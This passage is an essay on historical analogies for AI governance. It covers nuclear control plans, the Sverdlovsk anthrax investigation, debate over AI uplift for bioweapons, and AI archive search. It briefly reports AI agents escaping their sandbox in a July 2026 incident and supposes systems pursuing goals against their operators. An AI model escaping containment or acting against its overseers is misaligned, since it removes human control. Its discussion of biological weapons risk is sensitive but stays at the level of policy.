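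Reviewing the history of the issue would have raised other questions. The last nationwide vaccination campaign, against polio, had reached 100 million people over two seasons, and Sencer was proposing to reach about twice as many in half the time. Neustadt and Fineberg list six problems that nobody warned Ford about in March, including serious side effects, children's doses and liability insurance. They think officials could have found signs of all six, though most of Ford's aides disagreed.

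Vaccination began on 1 October, and by 16 December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. In that time doctors found only one human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. They also found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. Cooper suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed. By January the estimated risk was about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated and one death per 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Officials would have readily accepted that risk in a severe pandemic, but with no pandemic it was enough to end the programme.

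The study later became a precedent. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, examined the 2009 vaccine campaign against another new strain, H1N1. Officials had paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's study, but the government's messages, the press reports and the public's beliefs about the vaccine still did not match. Knowing the history was apparently not enough to solve the communication problem, which may be harder than deciding what to do.

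### What Baruch proposed

The most common analogy in AI governance is the attempt to control nuclear weapons, and the first plan for doing so was the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

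The order of these steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. It proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones first, with controls to follow. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Neither government behaved as if it expected the plan to succeed. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the Americans tested two of theirs in the Pacific that July. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer could have worked or whether Stalin would have rejected any deal that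 left him without a bomb.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons about powerful technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. They conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that the support can be shallow and cynical. They think secrecy is likely to matter and may do harm. They also think that scientists can have real influence if they understand politics, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy.

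Their first conclusion is the most useful for AI because a single case is enough to support it. In 1946 a great power proposed something similar to an international authority over AI, an idea people often dismiss as one no great power would ever propose. The case cannot show that such a proposal would succeed, and it gives some reason to expect rivals to argue over who has to disarm first.

### Four technologies compared

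In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He asks which features of those technologies affected attempts to govern them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
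| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology is Vermeer's example of governance by states. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Authorities could monitor physical things such as uranium, test explosions and missiles. With the internet, by contrast, the US government funded the early research, was an important first customer, and then left technical standards to private bodies.

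The US government's attempt to control encryption is a cautionary precedent. It classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined foreign users got it anyway. American software firms probably lost sales, and the deliberately weakened versions left security holes that people were still finding in 2023. The governance of genetic engineering began better. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for resuming them. Agreement on editing human embryos was harder to reach, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

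Vermeer matches these models to three possible futures. If dangerous AI requires large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, a system like the one for nuclear weapons may suit it. If AI turns out to pose little risk, the internet model may be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he suggests learning from genetic engineering and being cautious about copying the controls on encryption.

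The third match is the weakest. AI that is dangerous, dual-use, easy to build and impossible to control through hardware has exactly the features in the encryption column. Vermeer recommends the genetic engineering model because it worked better, at least at first, not because genetic engineering is more like AI. He says it worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks, and that AI researchers do not agree. His "No" for dual use also depends on treating synthetic biology and biological weapons as a separate subject, which leaves out the part of genetic engineering that matters most to biosecurity.

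The report is stronger on Alexander's question about what would change the answer. Vermeer says controlling hardware may stop working if people can create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Officials could start looking for evidence of this now.

### An agency or a treaty for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. The agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a book on the agency, is sceptical of such direct comparisons. Her essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, written after the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, argues that nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprint.

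Röhrlich objects partly because people get the nuclear side of the comparison wrong. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create, and several of the people involved doubted that anyone could prevent the spread of the bomb, contrary to the common story that Hiroshima shocked world leaders into stopping it. Röhrlich also disputes the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was, and that states settled it by negotiation, adopting the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most secure ones available. President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to lead the field and make nuclear energy look respectable. If she is right, the lack of a clear line is a weaker argument against an AI agency than it seems, but such an agency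 would be slow to set up and its safeguards would have gaps.

The debate became more specific in 2025, when two proposals drew on nuclear history in different ways. In March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* for keeping chips and powerful models away from terrorists and rogue states. They relied on deterrence between great powers, expecting each to hold back because its rivals could sabotage any bid for dominance. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement under which the United States, China and others would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. These countries would enforce the limit by tracking specialised chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

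Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They think the knowledge needed to build AI is too widespread for nonproliferation to work, and that trying to enforce it would concentrate power in a few hands. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues that governments should regulate particular applications of AI, not advanced models as such. It addresses a state policy report, but this main objection would also apply to a treaty. Jerry Kaplan went further in 2026 when he dismissed existential risk from AI, in effect denying the similarity on which the comparison is based.

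Chips give supporters of a treaty their strongest parallel with nuclear weapons, because they are physical and developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable systems. The parallel is weaker once a model has been trained. Someone who steals its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them without limit, which a thief cannot do with a bomb. Running the model also takes far less computing power than training it did. Controls on chips could therefore slow the arrival of a dangerous model but not contain one that has leaked.

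AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Vermeer expected a pause in AI development to fail without agreement on the risks, but thought that an incident that made the public starkly aware of them might change this. In July 2026, AI agents left their test environment. Supporters of a treaty can call this a warning, while opponents can call it a security failure that better engineering would fix. People who did not say beforehand what kind of incident would change their minds can interpret this one to fit the view they already held.

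### A day of history in Washington

Some researchers have given policymakers prepared historical material to see how they use it. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress. They practised backcasting, which means starting from a desirable future and working out how the world could have got there.

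One group received a scenario for 2045 called Rising Choir, in which an AI tool lets billions of people take part in direct democracy. The other received The Singularis, in which humans with and without AI enhancements live in harmony. Both groups spent the morning on their scenarios. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies from the industrial era, about technologies that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with inventions such as electricity, and monopolies. The groups then returned to their scenarios for the afternoon.

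The organisers noticed that participants mostly criticised the scenarios and stayed close to present-day politics in the morning, but talked more broadly in the afternoon, about institutions that might need rebuilding and how regulation had affected earlier industries. The organisers think the history helped, but say they did not formally evaluate its influence. The discussion might have broadened without the history at lunch, since people who have spent a morning criticising a scenario may well be ready to move on. Most of the participants also already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

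The written record also needs some source criticism. Its summary of one afternoon discussion cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people had thought. DeepSeek became widely known for this in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the writers seem to have added at least one later thought of their own to the account.

Lempert and colleagues suggest that organisers could do better next time by surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and running several workshops, only some of which include the history. This would not be very expensive, and it would test a claim that historians have long based on little more than experience.

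### Objections to analogy

Critics often complain that people choose whichever historical analogy suits the conclusion they want. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined this in *Analogies at War*, a 1992 study of how the United States decided to fight in Vietnam. Sceptics had argued that officials used history mainly to justify decisions they had already made. Khong found that analogies, above all with the Korean War, had also shaped the officials' private deliberations. But officials picked analogies for superficial similarities and kept using them when the evidence contradicted them. This is in some ways worse than what the sceptics described, because officials who had misled themselves could not have corrected the mistake just by being honest.

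Both problems are easy to find in work on AI. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy the way they were governed, so his report tests popular analogies and may miss better ones. The treaty's supporters drew one policy from the Cold War, and *Superintelligence Strategy* draws another. At the workshop, participants who had just heard the same presentation disagreed about whether regulation or the unions had killed innovation in the railways. Listing similarities and differences does not prevent this, since people can choose what to list, but it at least gives opponents specific claims to dispute.

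A more mathematical objection is that there are too few cases. In February 1976 Edwin Kilbourne, a leading American influenza expert, noted that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968 and concluded that the next was due in 1979, though he admitted that this was perhaps simplistic. A new strain, the "Russian flu", did appear in late 1977, so he was not far off, but three dates cannot establish a cycle. Vermeer's table has the same problem, because its four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways and it covers only four cases. Encryption is the only technology in the table without physical assets to control, and the only one whose governance he describes as a failure. It is also a case in which government and industry stopped agreeing about what the rules were for. One example cannot show which of these caused the failure, or whether it took both.

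Finally, AI may have no precedent. Unlike uranium, AI agents can look for a way out of containment, and those in the July 2026 incident got out of their sandbox. If future systems can pursue goals against the wishes of the people who run them, the history of any earlier technology leaves out the main danger. This is a good reason not to use nuclear history to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but a weaker reason to ignore what it shows about how people behave. Governments would still have to decide whether to trust one another's inspectors, and companies would still have reasons to keep quiet about accidents.

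Historians' practical reply to all three objections is that decision-makers will use analogies whatever scholars think of them. Mathews wrote to the budget director without asking a historian, and Altman brought up the IAEA without waiting for Röhrlich's view. Even the Internet Governance Project's critical review, which has a section headed "Really Bad History", praises the advice to compare AI's risks with those of earlier technologies such as search engines. If analogies are unavoidable, it is better to use ones that someone has tested.

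This is a good argument for doing the test, but decision-makers may still ignore the result. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum explaining point by point why South Vietnam was not Korea. It was close to a model list of differences, but it did not stop the war. In 1976 the budget office's staff put their hardest questions about the vaccination programme into a paper for Ford, and Cooper disposed of them quickly. Neustadt and Fineberg did not think the questions were very good, and the staff had only a few days and poor contacts among the scientists. Alexander had a much better question, but nobody proposed inviting him to the White House.

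## Interviews and archives in the study of biological weapons

Neustadt and Fineberg could reconstruct the swine flu decision because American officials opened their files and answered questions. A government hiding a weapons programme does neither, and may also confiscate other people's records or publish a false account. Researchers have still learned a good deal about such programmes, partly by talking to people who had no connection with them.

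### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals that people usually catch through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. Western newspapers reported the outbreak early in 1980. Soviet officials said that tainted meat had caused it, while US agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. If the US agencies were right, the Soviet Union might have been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

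Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, repeatedly asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate. At first they offered him only meetings with doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In 1988 two of these doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases. They attributed 79 of them, including all 64 deaths, to eating infected meat and the other 17 to infection through the skin. Meselson and three of his later co-authors, who took part in the meetings, thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence, so they did not begin their own study convinced that the Soviet account was false.

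By the time the investigators reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Boris Yeltsin, the region's most senior Communist official in 1979, was president of Russia. A newspaper had just quoted him as saying that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He gave no details. The chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament doubted the claim, and other officials disputed it.

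In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explain how they worked without the hospital records, which local medical officials told them the KGB had confiscated. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate the families. The list had been compiled from KGB records, so they had good reason to check it. In the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, they found 61 grave markers with names from the list and five with no legible name. The list also included 41 of the 42 people in pathologists' autopsy notes and 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead on various hospital lists.

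These records came from different places, and falsifying all of them in the same way would have been hard. The list therefore seems close to complete for the city. Its completeness is less certain for Compound 19, the military site with the laboratory, where about 5,000 people lived. Five of them were on the list, but the team did no interviews there.

### What the families remembered

Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist in the sociology department of Boston College, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list and with nine survivors or their relatives. Meselson said in a magazine profile (Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*) that the team had not known whether families would throw the interviewers out, but "everybody gave them tea and cake."

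Guillemin mainly wanted to know where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. The compensation list gave only home addresses, and most people of working age spend the day somewhere else. From the interviews and other records, the team learned where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. They then mapped where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven of them were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived in the zone.

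Nine patients had looked like exceptions because they neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city. Families and friends said that five of them were military reservists who had attended classes that week at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. One household still had diary notes confirming the date.

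The reservists' cases made it possible to date the accident. If they caught anthrax at the base, the spores could not have reached them before Monday morning, and the first patient whose date of onset is known fell ill on Wednesday. Weather records from the city's airport show that, between those times, the wind blew along the line of cases only on Monday, for most of the day. Fewer than 2% of the airport's reports for the rest of April recorded wind from that direction.

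Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages to the south, as the Soviet account claimed, but all six lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The timing also fits the Soviet account poorly, since the meat could have caused the outbreak only if the animals fell ill first. The earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April, a day after the first dated human case. Other documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no diagnosis for either.

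Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April and drifted south on the wind.

Laboratory work had already done much to discredit the story about meat. Russian pathologists performed the autopsies in 1979, and the findings they published in the early 1990s showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. But the autopsies could not show where the victims inhaled them. Scientists have since reconstructed the pathogen's genome from the autopsy specimens, and Infection Control Today reports that investigators now routinely compare such genomes with a database to identify or exclude possible sources. Even a perfect match would not have shown that five men from other parts of the city had been at an army base on a particular Monday.

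The families were remembering events from thirteen years earlier, but most people can remember where a husband worked, and some of what they said could be checked against documents. By 1992 the Russian press had questioned the meat explanation, which may have influenced some memories. Still, it is hard to see how dozens of households could have produced a line of cases parallel to the wind, by accident or design. A more serious concern is that the team generally mapped daytime workers at their workplaces, which they acknowledge may somewhat understate how many people were exposed at home. This rule could change the location of some cases but would hardly explain why the zone ended at Compound 19.

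Nobody has explained why the outbreak killed no one under 24. The team's estimates of how much material escaped differ by a factor of 150, because scientists did not know how much a person has to inhale to fall ill. The team also could not determine what the staff had been doing or what had gone wrong.

### Records of the Soviet programme

Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. Brickley writes that the accident happened during the development of biological weapons, which is probably right but goes further than the 1994 study. Historians needed documents or insiders to establish what such sites were for, and for a long time they had almost none. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, very little was known about such work between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected to the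 United Kingdom.

Some of the most revealing documents come from the private papers of Vitaly Kataev, who worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee and kept notes and copies of what crossed his desk. The journalist David Hoffman used them in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race. They include a memorandum from May 1990 in which Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, told Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme, just after American and British diplomats had complained about it. The memorandum shows that Gorbachev knew about the programme by then at the latest, and that knowledge of it was not confined to soldiers and scientists. But Zaikov was explaining a treaty breach to his superior and may have made it look smaller or older than it was, so the memorandum is better evidence of what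 Gorbachev had been told than of what the programme had done.

The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who combined documents with interviews of former participants. After the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made drugs and vaccines. This was good cover because research on weapons looks much like research on medicines.

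According to Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), the Soviet programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, while most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100. They cite Leitenberg and his co-authors, who found so little evidence of a Soviet doctrine for biological warfare that the military may never have worked out how to use these weapons on a battlefield. Either the relevant files are still closed, or the programme ran for decades without a clear purpose.

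Western governments failed to notice most of this. Cross and Carus write that US intelligence grossly underestimated the programme as the Cold War was ending. A former director of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the US government, called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. That judgement deserves some caution because it comes from a remark at a workshop in about 2005.

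Historians of the American programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, have an easier task, but they also look beyond official files. Adriana Fraser, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, has read the papers of Ira Baldwin, the programme's scientific director during the Second World War. He returned to his university in 1945, but his letters show that he kept advising the programme for the rest of his career. In the 1950s, when young scientists who had been drafted asked for posts at Fort Detrick, the programme's headquarters, he helped them get one. Fraser also found a steel company's 1961 sales brochure that advertised, with photographs, safety equipment the company had made for Fort Detrick.

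### Skills that were hard to pass on

Interviews with former weapons scientists have also helped researchers understand why most programmes achieved so little. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is specialised knowledge. Much of it is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Officials often overlook this obstacle and assume that anyone with the right organism, equipment and scientific papers can make a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a weapons proliferation specialist at George Mason University with a doctorate in development economics, draws her evidence from archives and from interviews with American and Soviet scientists.

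In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she gave examples of how long scientists take to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new site called Vector with leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn the work, even though experienced colleagues from another site trained them. American scientists told her that their programme, which had no such teachers, took about two decades to reach a similar point. Expertise with one organism also does not transfer well to another, so a group that fails with one and switches has to learn much of the work again.

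Organisation matters as much as individual skill in this argument. Discussing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe its five cases: the American and Soviet programmes, the smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Rigid planning and secrecy led some Soviet staff to fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. Aum Shinrikyo lost skills when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. In a journal article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes a programme's work particularly difficult by limiting who can learn from whom.

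Kathleen Vogel, who joined her for some of the interviews, makes a related argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), which criticises threat assessments that concentrate on technology and leave out the social conditions in which people use it. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, equipment and written recipes were not enough. This implies that governments that count only materials and equipment will overestimate some threats, as the United States did in Iraq.

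In an interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. He kept thinking of things the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. American scientists did the same. They may have overlooked their own skills until someone made them think about each stage, as her theory predicts. But listing every difficulty in a task would probably make anyone think it harder, and the interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

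Like Vermeer's four technologies, the case histories are also too few to separate causes. Money, political priority, management and skill all varied between the five programmes, so it is hard to tell how much tacit knowledge contributed to any failure. The Soviet programme shows that a large state can overcome these obstacles to some extent. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion of the book, cites a report that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after signing the treaty. The figure comes from a 1998 newspaper article about a defector, who may have had reason to impress his audience. But even a much smaller amount would be hard to describe as failure.

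Eden also wondered whether the argument would hold for newer genetic tools and how anyone would find out. Language models, AI systems that generate text and can answer follow-up questions, have since made that question more urgent.

### RAND's challenge

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They derive elements that make technical projects succeed from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and from earlier attempts to document laboratory work on viruses. They argue that a language model can put these elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already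 guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

A draft from June 2025, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, said that it might already be too late for better tests of models to make a difference. The summary of the final version, from December, says instead that better tests might help but that broader measures may still be needed.

Their argument exposes a weakness in the older one. If an experienced scientist can explain a skill once someone asks the right questions, it could always have been put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own interviewees described many of the things a beginner would need to know. She also accepts, following the sociologist Harry Collins, that people could in principle make some tacit knowledge explicit, although she thinks they have to work together to pass it on.

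Brent and McKelvey showed that the models gave accurate guidance, but they did not show that a beginner could carry it out. The Norwegian case proves that such a project is possible, but one success is little evidence of how often people fail, and those who fail rarely become case studies. Explosives are chemicals, which behave more predictably than living organisms, a difference central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

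### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on this disagreement comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

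Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful, since two more completions would have put the language model group ahead.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks. It suggested that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped somewhat, or not at all, but they probably did not triple the chance of success.

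The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 69% of people kept cells alive in the laboratory, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

These results count against both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Accurate text was clearly not enough to make most novices competent, although Brent and McKelvey's argument might lead one to expect that it would be. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. But more than half of the internet group managed the cell task without a teacher, even though specialists had expected it to be hard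 because it depends on practised technique and a trained eye. Participants did much worse at a task that required them to choose the right materials and genetic sequences, which is largely a matter of explicit information. The models often gave wrong answers on that task, and newer models may well be better at it.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They worked alone, so it did not test the effects of the management and secrecy that hampered past programmes. The scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied were already experts when they began weapons work, whereas Hong's participants were learning the basics. Neither study shows how much a language model would help a trained biologist, who could spot its mistakes and ask better questions.

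The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and would presumably have welcomed a reassuring result. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

AI companies have released much stronger models since then, and no public trial of this kind seems to have tested 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is reasonable evidence that beginners using mid-2025 models were not close to being able to make a virus, but weak evidence about beginners today.

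### Will states start an arms race?

States have money, trained scientists and time, so they could benefit from new technology even if novices cannot. Some analysts fear that advances in biology and AI will tempt one government to develop biological weapons and frighten its rivals into doing the same, but Cross and Carus consider such an arms race highly unlikely. Only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government named two countries as having programmes, Russia and North Korea, and expressed concerns about Iran and China.

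Cross and Carus think governments have mostly stayed away from biological weapons because they are not very useful in war. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use they identify. A contagious disease could also spread back to the country that released it. Biological weapons don't fit the usual pattern of an arms race either, in which each side can see and count what the other has, because governments hide these programmes and a rival cannot tell whether it is behind. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of developing biological weapons, and no country is known to have started a programme in response. Cross and Carus are more worried about assassinations and sabotage.

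The argument about usefulness is fairly persuasive, but the Soviet Union built its huge programme anyway. Cross and Carus call that programme an anomaly, but also show that scientific advisers and bureaucracies have started programmes with only vague ideas about how anyone would use the weapons. A government could make the same mistake again. The low number of known programmes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cross and Carus say intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes, and that Western governments seem to have had no idea how extensive Japan's was. Agencies also missed tens of thousands of employees in the Soviet programme, so they could miss a programme with a few hundred people elsewhere.

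Cross had sounded more worried four months earlier. *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (Mauroni and Cross, 2025) argued that new biotechnology had transformed the threat and that American planning was out of date. According to a summary in *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), Mauroni and Cross accept that public sources do not prove China has an active weapons programme, but think it could turn civilian research to military use if its leaders chose to. The two articles are compatible, because one country could develop a useful weapon without others rushing to copy it. But someone who reads only the later article could become too confident that no country will develop one.

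## Using AI to search and read historical archives

Historians of American policy often have more files than they could ever read, unlike historians of the Soviet weapons programme in the same decades, who have too few. History Lab, the group Matthew Connelly founded at Columbia University, has collected over 5 million declassified documents, or about 18 million pages. Reading them at a page a minute, forty hours a week, would take more than 140 years. In September 2025 the lab opened History Lab AI, which lets anyone ask questions about the collection in plain English. In the announcement, *Columbia University's History Lab Unveils Revolutionary AI-Powered Archive* (2025), Connelly suggested that work that once took years of searching in one archive after another might now take minutes.

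The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Several steps separate the source document from the answer, and an error at one step usually carries through the rest unnoticed.

### From the page to the answer

The first step is scanning. Hasty scanning can skip or blur pages, and bulk scanning can combine several documents into one file. Someone then has to work out where each document ends, and a mistake can attach a memorandum to the wrong author or date.

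Next, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text. Older programs mostly confuse letters that look alike. Newer vision-language models, which process images and text together, also use language patterns learned in training to predict damaged words. They make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes read like real text.

The software then splits the text into passages, because the model can only process a limited amount at once. According to the lab's launch slides, *History Lab AI*, its passages are 512 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. The slides equate this to about 750 words, but English text normally has more tokens than words, so 400 is probably closer. The lab recommends overlapping the passages so that text at a boundary keeps its context. Overlap does not help if a report makes a claim on page 2 and withdraws it on page 9, or if only the first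 passage shows who wrote the document.

An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "boats" can then find a document that mentions only "naval craft". *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for a more accountable archive search, notes that errors in the text can change its apparent meaning during this conversion and make the search less precise. *HistoRAG* (2026), which describes a similar tool for local history, cites a benchmark in which searches failed even when few words were wrong. A single wrong word can matter a great deal if it is, for example, the name of the laboratory a researcher is looking for.

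To answer a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. History Lab measures closeness by cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d, each a list of n numbers, the formula is

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, a question with the vector (3, 4) and a passage with the vector (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage with the vector (4, −3) gives 0 for the same question. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

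The search score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, which is only loosely related to whether the passage is true or important. A memorandum saying that spores escaped from a research facility and another denying it can have almost the same score. A memorandum that uses a code name for the facility may score too low to appear in the results. The lab advises users to imitate official language, for instance by asking for the CIA's "assessment" of the Soviet threat rather than its "feelings" about the Soviet Union.

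The system passes only the best matches to the language model. During the launch, a participant said that it gave five documents whatever the question and, when asked for more, replied that it had only five on the topic. The chat log, *History Lab AI*, was published by FDLP, the programme that supplies US government documents to libraries. If the participant was right, a user could easily think the archive held only five documents on a topic when the software was simply set to return five.

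Finally, the language model writes an answer from the passages. The lab says that citing only real documents reduces hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis. This is probably true, but a model can still misreport a real document or give it too much weight. Three passages may also look like three separate confirmations when they all come from one official, as the reports of New York's quarantine in 1918 did.

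A summary can also be accurate and leave out what matters. Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise the testimonies of Holocaust survivors and discussed the results in a 2025 essay, *Fragments, Not Prompts*. One survivor, Luisa D., recalled that when she was dying as a child, her mother cut her own finger to give her drops of blood. ChatGPT left this out. A few testimonies cannot show how often this happens, and a newer model might include the detail, particularly if someone asked about it. But a historian often learns what to ask by reading the whole account. A summary of the Sverdlovsk interviews could easily have omitted the day five reservists' classes began, which helped date the anthrax leak.

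Checking the answer against the original page catches invented quotations and misread names, but not relevant documents that the search missed. *TRACE* is meant to make the search easier to inspect by recording a verdict on the documents it retrieves and a written reason for its choices. A historian could then at least see why it left out a document it had retrieved.

### What the existing projects cover

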